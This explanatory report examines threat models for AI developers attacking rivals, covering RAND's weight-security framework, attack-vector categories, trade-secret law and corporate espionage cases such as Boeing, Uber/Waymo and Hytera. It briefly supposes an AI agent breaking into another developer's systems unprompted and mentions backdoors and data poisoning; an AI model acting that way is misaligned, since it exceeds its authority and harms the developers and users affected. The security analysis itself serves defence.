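# Could AI developers attack their rivals? Threat models drawn from industrial espionage, sabotage and state-backed theft

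## What would it mean for one AI developer to attack another?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, that train their own advanced AI models. They compete for customers, computer chips and a small pool of researchers. An attack on a developer is a deliberate, unauthorized attempt to take, corrupt or disable something it owns. The attacker might be a criminal, a foreign government or a rival developer.

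Security specialists analyse such possibilities using a threat model, a structured account of who might attack, what they want, how they could get it and what stands in their way. In its glossary entry *threat modeling*, the US standards agency NIST describes this as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. Both matter because even a valuable target is at little risk if nobody wants to attack it, or if those who do have no way in.

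### What a rival could want

Developers use computing capacity, data and algorithms to produce a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, because a single file or set of files contains the result of everything the company spent on those three inputs.

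Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to build and train better models, held in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the stage at which they help: designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, or running it more cheaply and effectively once it is in use. They range from tens of thousands of lines of code to ideas that can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. Together, these insights halved the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

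Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, with no further research, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. But using an insight requires chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang has none of these and would have to find a buyer, whereas a rival developer has all of them, so research secrets are probably worth more to a rival than to almost any other thief. These secrets also lose value over time, and some give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds the same thing.

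A developer's other assets are more familiar. Training data takes money and labour to gather and clean, but a thief can copy it like any other file. A data centre would be hard to steal, but an attacker could feasibly disrupt it. Staff remember insights that they could share outside the company. Customers provide revenue, and they can leave after a long outage or a run of bad answers.

### Stealing, corrupting and disabling

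Information security has three aims: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data and systems unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of an attack on each. Stealing model weights breaches confidentiality. Planting a backdoor, which is hidden model behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions, breaches integrity. Flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability. Attacks on integrity and availability are both forms of sabotage, which damages, degrades or delays another's work, whereas espionage copies it.

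A developer would have different reasons to steal from a rival than to sabotage it. Stealing a training method lets it do something it could not do before, whereas ruining a competitor's model gives it nothing to sell and also benefits every other competitor. Defences are also uneven. Banerjee and Aarne judge that companies already have a market incentive to protect availability, since outages directly cost them revenue, but that companies and governments give integrity too little attention.

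### What a rival may lawfully do

Much conduct that hurts a competitor is legal, and any count of attacks must exclude it. In the US, the boundary depends on the federal definition of a trade secret, which WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full. Information qualifies only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it. A method that a developer has published in a paper meets neither condition, and anyone may use it.

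Studying a rival's product is also allowed. The definition of "improper means" in the U.S. Code (2021) covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. It expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Outsiders can infer some insights from how a model behaves, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is harder to classify, and developers dispute whether doing it without permission is copying or theft.

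When a developer hires from a rival, the federal statute does not let a court bar the person from taking the job, and any conditions the court places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". California, home to several of the leading developers, goes further by rejecting a theory called inevitable disclosure, which some other states accept. Under that theory, a former employer can sue because a worker in a similar new job is bound to use what they know. The trade secret lawyer Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that California courts reject it on the ground that it would turn ordinary employment contracts into bans on working for competitors.

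So a researcher who joins a rival is allowed to bring ten years of skill and judgement, but not the source code. Many cases between these two are unclear. For example, a researcher who remembers that an expensive approach failed at the old company, and quietly steers the new one away from it, has given the new company valuable knowledge without copying any files.

### Four kinds of attacker

A hostile act that benefits a rival can begin with four quite different decision-makers.

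The first is the rival company itself, acting on its leaders' orders. It has the means to exploit what it takes, but also a great deal to lose. For trade secret theft alone, a US court can fine an organisation up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to that organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided through the theft. Its leaders would also have to trust everyone involved to stay quiet, in an industry where people often change employers.

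An employee acting alone may copy files before leaving, hoping that a rival will reward them. The employee already has legitimate access, so they don't need to break in. The rival may not know about the theft, and may be appalled to find out.

States can steal for a domestic company. They have large budgets and are patient, and RAND places the best-resourced of them in the highest of its five grades of attacker. Banerjee and Aarne think the main restraint on states is the risk of being identified, which could harm diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. The company that benefits may have asked for the theft or received the results without asking where they came from.

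In the last case, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks into or tampers with another developer's systems although nobody told it to. Fines and prison do not deter software, and the trade secret crimes Congress wrote depend on what the offender knew and intended, so they are hard to apply to an act that no human ordered.

These kinds overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee, and an employee can leave to found a company. The useful test is who decided to attack. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about integrity attacks, name states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main threats, but not rival companies. They set aside financially motivated groups in general because corrupting a model brings in little money compared with stealing its weights.

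Estimates go wrong when analysts confuse one kind of attacker with another. Suppose ten employees in a year leave developers with stolen files, each on their own initiative. An analyst who counts these as ten corporate attacks will conclude that executives are willing to order theft, and will probably recommend heavier penalties for companies, which would do little to stop employees acting alone. It would also be a mistake to assume a developer's secrets are safe because there is no evidence against any company's leadership, since a lone employee can cause the same loss. The attacker's identity has little effect on the damage, but it greatly affects how often attacks happen and which deterrents and defences work.

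### Theft, economic espionage and the new employer

"Industrial espionage" commonly means secretly obtaining a company's confidential information to benefit a competitor. US prosecutors mostly charge two narrower crimes, which Congress created together in 1996. For one of these, theft of trade secrets, they must prove that the defendant meant to use a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum prison term for this crime is 10 years per count.

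Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which means a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. They need not show that the benefit was economic or that the defendant meant to injure the owner of the secret. A private company does not count merely because it is abroad. As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* puts it, "a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China". A judge threw out seven economic espionage convictions of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on that point in August 2026 but left seven theft convictions standing, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets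 partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

Both statutes forbid altering or destroying a trade secret as well as copying it, so they could cover some sabotage. It is less clear how far US law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to corrupt a model. Banerjee and Aarne expect that, where no foreign government is involved, prosecutors would turn to the main federal computer crime law, but they know of no case that has tested that law on such conduct.

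Since 2016 the owner of a secret has also been able to sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Suing a departed employee who took files is fairly straightforward. Suing the company that hired the employee is much harder because, according to Tishler, the claimant has to show that the company itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret, or induced the employee to take it. It would be enough to show that a recruiter told the employee to bring confidential files, or that the job offer depended on handing them over. A claimant can also try to hold the company liable for an employee's wrongdoing on the job, but then needs facts suggesting that the employee used the secrets while working there. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed for lack of such facts in February 2026 and again in June, when the judge held that asking a candidate about past work does not amount to encouraging theft,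 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

### How good is the evidence?

News reports often run together claims of very different strength. Five grades are worth keeping apart.

- **Allegation.** Somebody says it happened, and no court has tested the claim. A civil complaint is an allegation however detailed it is, and so is a company's public statement that a named rival broke into its systems.
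- **Charge.** Prosecutors formally accuse someone of a crime. They can be wrong, or unable to prove it. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the US Justice Department dropped its first economic espionage prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise in the middle of the trial. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again.
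- **Court finding.** A judge or jury decides a question, and the question may be narrow. A judge who dismisses a suit at the outset has usually assumed the claimant's facts to be true and found that they do not add up to a legal claim. That leaves open what really happened.
- **Conviction.** A court finds a defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt, or accepts a guilty plea. Even this can come undone. In January 2026 the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* carried an FBI official's claim of a first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Within seven months the judge had set those counts aside.
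- **Admission.** The person or company responsible says so. An admission that only the other side reports is still an allegation: xAI says that its former engineer Xuechen Li admitted stealing secrets, and that is xAI's account.

### The cases nobody sees

A theft enters the public record only if the victim notices it and somebody then discloses it, and both steps often fail. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a secret shared over dinner leaves no log. Sabotage can also be hard to notice. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned training data can bias a model without leaving obvious traces in the finished system. A company that does discover a loss may keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers and investors.

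The use of a stolen secret is harder to detect from outside in AI than in older industries, where it tends to be visible, a problem Tishler discusses in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. In a 2019 case over self-driving cars, a judge granted an early order against a start-up partly because it had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a key employee left the claimant. The claimant's expert thought this impossible without the stolen code. That inference is weaker among AI developers because they release new capabilities all the time, and even the people who build a model cannot fully explain how it works. An outsider therefore has little hope of tracing one of a model's abilities to a particular stolen file.

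The cases that do surface are probably a skewed sample as well. A victim can find downloads to a personal account in its own logs, but evidence of an order from a rival's executives would be inside the rival, where the victim cannot look. Careless thieves are also caught more often than careful ones. The judge in Ding's case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and a more competent theft might never have reached court.

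No one can therefore estimate the rate of theft from the public record. Five publicly reported thefts would imply ten in total if half of all thefts become public, but 250 if one in fifty does. The five cases don't show which share is closer to the truth, and five may itself be an overcount because some public accusations are unfounded.

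## How could a rival obtain a model's weights or research secrets?

Experts can judge which routes a thief might take and how much money and skill each would need, even though undetected thefts can't be counted. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies. The rest included national security officials, security specialists from industry and two experts on insiders, the employees and contractors who have legitimate access. The study covers only the theft of weights, not attacks that corrupt a model, such as data poisoning.

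### Nine kinds of route

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes that would bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories:

- Running unauthorized code: using a software flaw to run the attacker's own program on the company's machines.
- Compromising existing credentials: getting hold of the passwords or digital keys of someone entitled to enter.
- Undermining the access control system: defeating the mechanism that decides who may enter.
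- Bypassing the primary security system: finding a copy of the weights, or a way in, that the company guards less well.
- AI-specific attacks: exploiting machine learning software, or the answers a model gives.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks: eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no internet connection.
- Unauthorized physical access: getting into buildings or equipment.
- Supply chain attacks: going through a supplier the company trusts.
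- Human intelligence: bribing, pressuring or planting people.

RAND listed a route if it found a real attack that had succeeded that way on any kind of digital system. It also listed routes that most experts who commented thought were new but likely, and routes for which several of them vouched for cases that remain secret. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes somewhere. Blocking one does little to block the others, so a bribed engineer can still steal the weights from a company with excellent password rules.

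### Grades of attacker and levels of defence

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines people, time, money and existing access.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with some expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial espionage group or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
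| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group on an ordinary operation | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND's OC3 category includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled researchers because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but does have a staff pass and a login. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have advantages that money can't buy, such as legal cover from their own government and the power to intercept communications.

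There are five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and a system at each level can probably stop attackers of the grade with the same number. SL1 means using standard commercial products sensibly. SL2 means applying industry best practice thoroughly, but it does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level. At SL3, the defender assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access, so the defender cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and restricts what those people can do with them.

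RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the lower ones, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

### Reading the estimates

RAND scores every route from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker, with each score representing a range of probabilities. The human intelligence category is closest to what one company might try against another. Its scores for a weak, a middling and a strong attacker, converted into percentages, are as follows.

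| Route | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
| Leverage over the organisation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
| Access the organisation itself approves | Up to 20% | 20–40% | Over 80% |

An amateur fails by all of these routes, and a top state operation will probably succeed by all of them. Results in the middle column vary by route. A crime syndicate could probably corrupt or frighten an existing employee, but would struggle to get its own person hired.

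These percentages are easy to overinterpret because they assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, and a leading developer should be better defended. They also cover only a single step. RAND counts an attack as successful if it helps the thief towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the whole theft succeeds about one time in three.

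Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance that at least one succeeds. RAND describes routes with the lowest score as "likely infeasible", yet that score allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. If ten attackers each have an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent.

### Are the numbers worth anything?

The main objection to these figures is that they are opinions, as RAND acknowledges. No one has data on enough real attempts to bribe AI engineers, for example, to calculate a success rate. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the scores reflect what the researchers call a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND set an expert's view aside only where documented attacks contradicted it.

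Experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed widely on human intelligence, supply chains, physical break-ins and what states can do. They mostly agreed that nobody knows the answers for AI-specific attacks. The percentages for bribery and job candidates are therefore among the more contested in the study, though those in the OC1 and OC3 columns are more reliable than those in the OC5 column.

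RAND replies that a count of known attacks would also mislead, because it would miss the best ones. Skilled intruders often stay undetected for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND thinks its scores may well be too low for this reason. This is a good argument about states but a weaker one about companies, because many secret government operations are not evidence of many secret corporate ones.

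The scores are also more than two years old, and RAND meant them to describe feasibility at the time. It gave amateurs the lowest score for finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that can find such flaws, which can help attackers break in as well as help defenders repair software. The gap between an amateur and a professional is probably narrower now than the scores imply.

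The order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size, because it is hard to dispute that bribery is easier for a crime syndicate than for a hobbyist, or that planting staff takes more patience than most criminals have.

### Where a commercial rival belongs

A leading AI developer could fund an attack on the scale of a state's. RAND cites an estimate that training one Google model, Gemini Ultra, cost nearly $200 million, which is twenty times the budget of an OC4 operation. Its skill is harder to judge. A developer employs excellent engineers and a security team, and could hire people with experience of offensive hacking. But it cannot buy the legal cover or the power to intercept communications that define OC4, let alone the decades of preparation behind OC5. A well-funded rival's capability probably falls between OC3, which RAND defines as including industrial espionage organisations,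 and OC4.

RAND's estimates include the attacker's willingness to go ahead despite the costs and risks, but each score describes whichever attacker in a grade is best placed to carry out the attack, which may not be a rival company. For extortion, it is presumably a criminal gang. A company has a reputation and customers to lose, and staff who might report it to the police, so the 60–80 percent figure is almost no guide to whether it would try extortion. The same is true of the scores for most of the physical routes.

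A rival that rules out methods that could send its executives to prison can still hire people, ask them questions, listen at conferences and study what its competitors release. These methods are fairly tame, and many are legal. A typical rival is therefore much less willing to take risks than an OC3 attacker.

A rival does not have to steal the files itself. An employee of the victim who decides to copy them already has OC3 access, and the rival can benefit just by not asking where a new recruit's ideas came from. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A defender worried about competitors should therefore plan for OC3 even if it thinks no competitor would order a theft. Help from a government would put a rival above OC3.

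### Why research secrets are harder to guard

A model's weights are at least easy to locate. They fill a very large file, terabytes in size for the biggest models, and a developer can keep every copy on a few guarded servers. Most users never need to read the file, so the company can let them send questions and receive answers without letting them copy it. The file's size also slows a thief down. If a company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, stealing one terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives the company a chance to notice. RAND recommends work on physical limits of this kind.

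Algorithmic insights have no such natural protection. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the RAND framework to them and identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. An insight can exist as code, in a document or in an engineer's memory, and a thief needs only one of these. Its value also has little to do with its size. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that the transformer attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

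An insight is also harder to keep secret when more people need it. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers across the company apply them. RAND argued in 2024 that a model's design, or architecture, is harder to protect than its weights because it is far smaller and far more people have to know it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their ratings on the views of 20 experts, fewer than RAND consulted in 2024. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025 and the rest contributed remotely. The experts rated human intelligence, and exploiting weaknesses in the victim's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. In RAND's 2024 study, amateurs had the lowest score on every human intelligence route.

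The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 experts gave yes-or-no answers that the researchers converted to a five-point scale. The difference still makes sense, since bribing an engineer takes money and nerve, while an employee can disclose the same information just by saying too much in a conference talk. A rival's researchers are quite likely to be in the audience, and they can understand a stray remark better than almost anyone.

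The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five grades of attacker and divide knowledge more and more strictly from ISL2 upwards. ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, a programme for detecting insider threats, and separated networks. ISL4 and ISL5 would change daily life at a research company by requiring isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help.

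ISL3 matters most against a commercial rival because it corresponds to OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could probably reach it and still look like a normal company. A developer that fears only competitors can therefore avoid the most burdensome restrictions, which are meant to stop states. It must still protect its weights, because each insight level assumes suitable protection for the models, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

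### Which is worth more to a competitor?

A rival with chips and skilled staff can use a stolen insight straight away, and its value can be roughly estimated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed for the same result halves every eight months, which is roughly a threefold saving each year. At that pace, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as much computing to match the leader. If a training run costs the leader $200 million, the laggard pays about $600 million for the same result, and it pays a similar premium on its next model unless it catches up.

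The $400 million difference is the most that one theft could save on that run. It reflects a whole year of improvements, so a thief who steals one trick would gain only a fraction of it. But some individual ideas are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A competitor who had learned of it before its publication could have made every later model much more useful.

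Good methods can help a developer do more with limited hardware. Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed competitively with leading US models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing and budget, at least partly because of algorithmic innovations. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on one final training run, but that figure excludes earlier research, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. DeepSeek benefited from these methods because it already had the machines and people to use them.

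Stolen weights are worth more the further behind the thief is. *Securing AI Model Weights* put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), so using a stolen model would cost almost nothing compared with training it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, which would make them extremely valuable to a company that is years behind.

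Stolen weights would be of modest value to a close competitor. Such a company already has a model of similar quality, and the stolen one will be out of date within a generation or two. Selling access to it would also be risky, because many of the company's own engineers would have to work on it and customers might notice a resemblance to the original. The copy would probably be most useful as a source of clues about how the other company trained it. Leading developers therefore have more reason to want each other's insights than each other's weights, and insights are also harder to guard.

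### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

RAND wrote that the weights of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both became available to the public, which differs from one company secretly taking another's model. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and noted that security varies across the industry.

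As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's finished weights. The closest to a confirmed case is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October an intruder used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks later confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's notice, lists unfinished model weights among the affected material.

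These were customers' unfinished models, not a leading developer's flagship, and the thieves may not have wanted them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. According to 杨, the group wanted login tokens so it could resell access to AI models on the black market. Another breach, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks has not said who was responsible for it, and nothing public links either breach to a rival AI developer.

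## How have companies stolen from their competitors?

In the seven cases below, all from older industries, the evidence implicates a company as well as the person who took the files. Each company gained from another's secrets, or stood to gain if the accusations are true. Two of these companies were not strictly competitors, since Tokyo Electron sells machines to TSMC and Sinovel was American Superconductor's customer.

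| Taker and victim | Who carried it | What they took | Management's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing from Lockheed Martin | Engineer hired from Lockheed | Tens of thousands of pages | Disputed | About $1 billion of launches lost; $615 million settlement that also covered another scandal |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit from TSMC | Former employee, through ex-colleagues | Photographed technical material | Failed to supervise | About $5 million; prison for four people |
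| Uber from Waymo | Engineer who left to found a start-up | About 14,000 files | Knew of the risk, denied using the files | Shares worth about $245 million |
| Hytera from Motorola | Three recruited engineers | Documents and source code | Directed it | Over $400 million in damages; guilty plea |
| Sinovel from American Superconductor | Paid engineer | Turbine control code | Company convicted | About $59 million |
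| Ticketmaster from CrowdSurge | Recruit with old passwords | Client and sales information | Division head pleaded guilty | $10 million fine; $110 million civil settlement |
| Deel from Rippling (alleged) | Alleged paid spy | Sales and customer information | Alleged; Deel denies it | Lawsuits on both sides |

### Boeing and the rocket documents

In the late 1990s Boeing and Lockheed Martin were competing to launch US Air Force satellites on a new generation of rockets. The Air Force wanted two suppliers in case one rocket failed, so each company was bidding for the larger share. In October 1998 Boeing won 19 of the first 28 launches, which the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006) attributes to Boeing's low prices.

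Boeing's team included Kenneth Branch, an engineer who had worked on Lockheed's bid. In June 1999 a Boeing employee told management that a colleague, William Erskine, had hired Branch in return for Lockheed's documents. Boeing investigated and fired both men in August. It told Lockheed and the Air Force about a few relatively insignificant documents, and little happened for two years. Lockheed then learned through a civil lawsuit that Boeing had more of its documents, according to *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty before the Senate Committee*.

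Boeing disclosed two Lockheed documents in 1999, two boxes in April 2002 and ten boxes in April 2003, according to *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* (Ray, 2003). The Air Force put the total at about 25,000 pages and complained that Boeing had taken about four years to hand them all over. Lockheed later counted more than 42,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing's Misconduct Is Detailed in Memo*.

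Much of the material concerned costs and prices. An internal Air Force memo, which the newspaper obtained from court filings, cites independent pricing experts who concluded that the documents helped Boeing calculate Lockheed's bid to within 2.4 percent. If Lockheed had bid $100 million for a launch, Boeing could have estimated the bid to within $2.4 million and known how low to bid to undercut it.

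In July 2003 the Air Force announced that Boeing had committed "serious and substantial violations of federal law". This was an administrative finding, not a court verdict. The Air Force moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed, gave Lockheed three new ones, and barred three Boeing units from new government contracts. The bar lasted a record 20 months, but the Air Force waived it when it had no alternative. In September 2003 it granted a second waiver so Boeing could launch a spy satellite, because Lockheed had no launch pad on the West Coast, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003).

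The $615 million settlement in 2006 resolved claims over both the Lockheed documents and Boeing's hiring of a senior Air Force official who had overseen its contracts, although the figure is often attributed to the documents alone. Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' conduct in return for an agreement not to prosecute the company. Branch and Erskine, whom a grand jury had indicted in 2003, were still awaiting trial when McNulty testified in 2006. Erskine had sued Boeing for his legal costs, maintaining that he acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Sues Boeing Over Legal Costs*.

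According to McNulty's testimony, the two sides disagreed about whether the documents gave Boeing an unfair advantage in winning the contract or were out of date and irrelevant. They also disagreed about whether people who had never seen the documents had worked out the final bid independently, and about the cost of moving launches to Lockheed. Both companies had priced their bids expecting many commercial customers, who never came, so by 2003 every launch cost more regardless of what Boeing had done. The settlement fixed a sum without resolving these disputes.

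### TSMC's former colleagues

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, buys equipment from Tokyo Electron. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit. Between 2023 and 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for information about its new 2-nanometre process, specifically about etching, the step that carves patterns into a chip. In the indictment, prosecutors said Chen photographed the material so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and qualify to supply them for mass production (summarised in 謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*).

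TSMC noticed irregularities during an internal investigation and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors detained three suspects within the month. On 27 April 2026 a specialist court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison (prosecutors had sought 14) and the two engineers to three and two years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). A fourth TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, received six years over secrets that investigators later found in Tokyo Electron's storage. The Supreme Court upheld the ten-year and six-year terms on 30 July 2026, and the two engineers did not appeal.

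The court fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit NT$150 million, about $5 million, for failing to supervise Chen. No one showed that the unit had ordered the theft, and according to Newsday, the judge thought Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". The court suspended the fine on condition that the unit pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury the rest. The unit did not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling in TSMC*). Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology reached third parties.

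Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee, deleted photographs Chen had taken of TSMC's secrets. The files later reappeared for unexplained reasons, and Lu then told Tokyo Electron, which told investigators. Lu confessed and received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence; an appeal was still pending at the end of July, according to 謝.

TSMC and Tokyo Electron kept doing business after the theft. TSMC's chairman told shareholders in June 2026 that Tokyo Electron was still a good supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). A customer that needs a supplier's machines is limited in how far it can punish that supplier, and the Air Force had the same problem with Boeing.

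### Recruits who brought files or passwords

Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files. He left soon afterwards and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber agreed to buy within months. Waymo became suspicious when a parts supplier accidentally copied it into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017.

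Uber's leaders had warning, because a forensic investigation commissioned by Uber's lawyers found before the purchase closed that Levandowski still had Google material. Uber had also agreed to protect him against some legal claims by Google. It went ahead with the purchase but denied throughout that Waymo's secrets had reached its cars. The two companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so the jury never decided whether they had. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its technology. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months, but he received a presidential pardon in January 2021 before serving any of it.

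Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese manufacturer of two-way radios, left much less doubt that the company itself was involved. Hytera was struggling to develop a digital radio when it hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia. According to the US appeals court that reviewed the case, the engineers downloaded thousands of documents and files, including source code, at Hytera's direction before they left Motorola. Hytera then spent about a decade selling radios that worked almost exactly like Motorola's.

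In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million from Hytera. The trial judge reduced that to $543.7 million, and in July 2024 the appeals court upheld more than $400 million for the trade secrets and told the judge to recalculate a smaller sum for copyright. In January 2025 Hytera pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case to conspiring to steal the secrets, an unusual admission for a company to make.

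Ticketmaster spied on CrowdSurge, which sold concert tickets to artists' fans ahead of the general sale, a business that Ticketmaster wanted. A former CrowdSurge manager joined Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, in 2013 and shared CrowdSurge passwords that still worked. Over the next two years, Ticketmaster employees looked at CrowdSurge's unpublished ticket pages to learn which artists it was signing, and tried to win those artists back. The former manager demonstrated the access at a company meeting in front of more than a dozen colleagues.

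The head of the Ticketmaster division involved pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to commit computer intrusion and wire fraud. Ticketmaster admitted the conduct in an agreement with prosecutors in December 2020 and paid a $10 million fine. Live Nation had already paid $110 million to settle a civil suit that also included complaints about monopoly power. By then CrowdSurge's successor, Songkick, had shut its ticketing business.

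### Paying someone who stays

American Superconductor, a US company, made the software and electronics that controlled the wind turbines of Sinovel, a Chinese manufacturer and by far its largest customer. In 2011 Sinovel secretly recruited an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the control code in return for a lucrative employment contract. Sinovel then stopped accepting deliveries and left large bills unpaid. American Superconductor discovered the theft after its staff found unreleased software running in a Sinovel turbine.

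The engineer admitted the theft and went to prison in Austria. A US jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and the company paid about $59 million, nearly all of it compensation, although the court put American Superconductor's losses at more than $550 million. American Superconductor also lost more than $1 billion of its stock market value and cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Some of this damage came from losing Sinovel as its main customer, which would have hurt the company even if Sinovel had written its own software.

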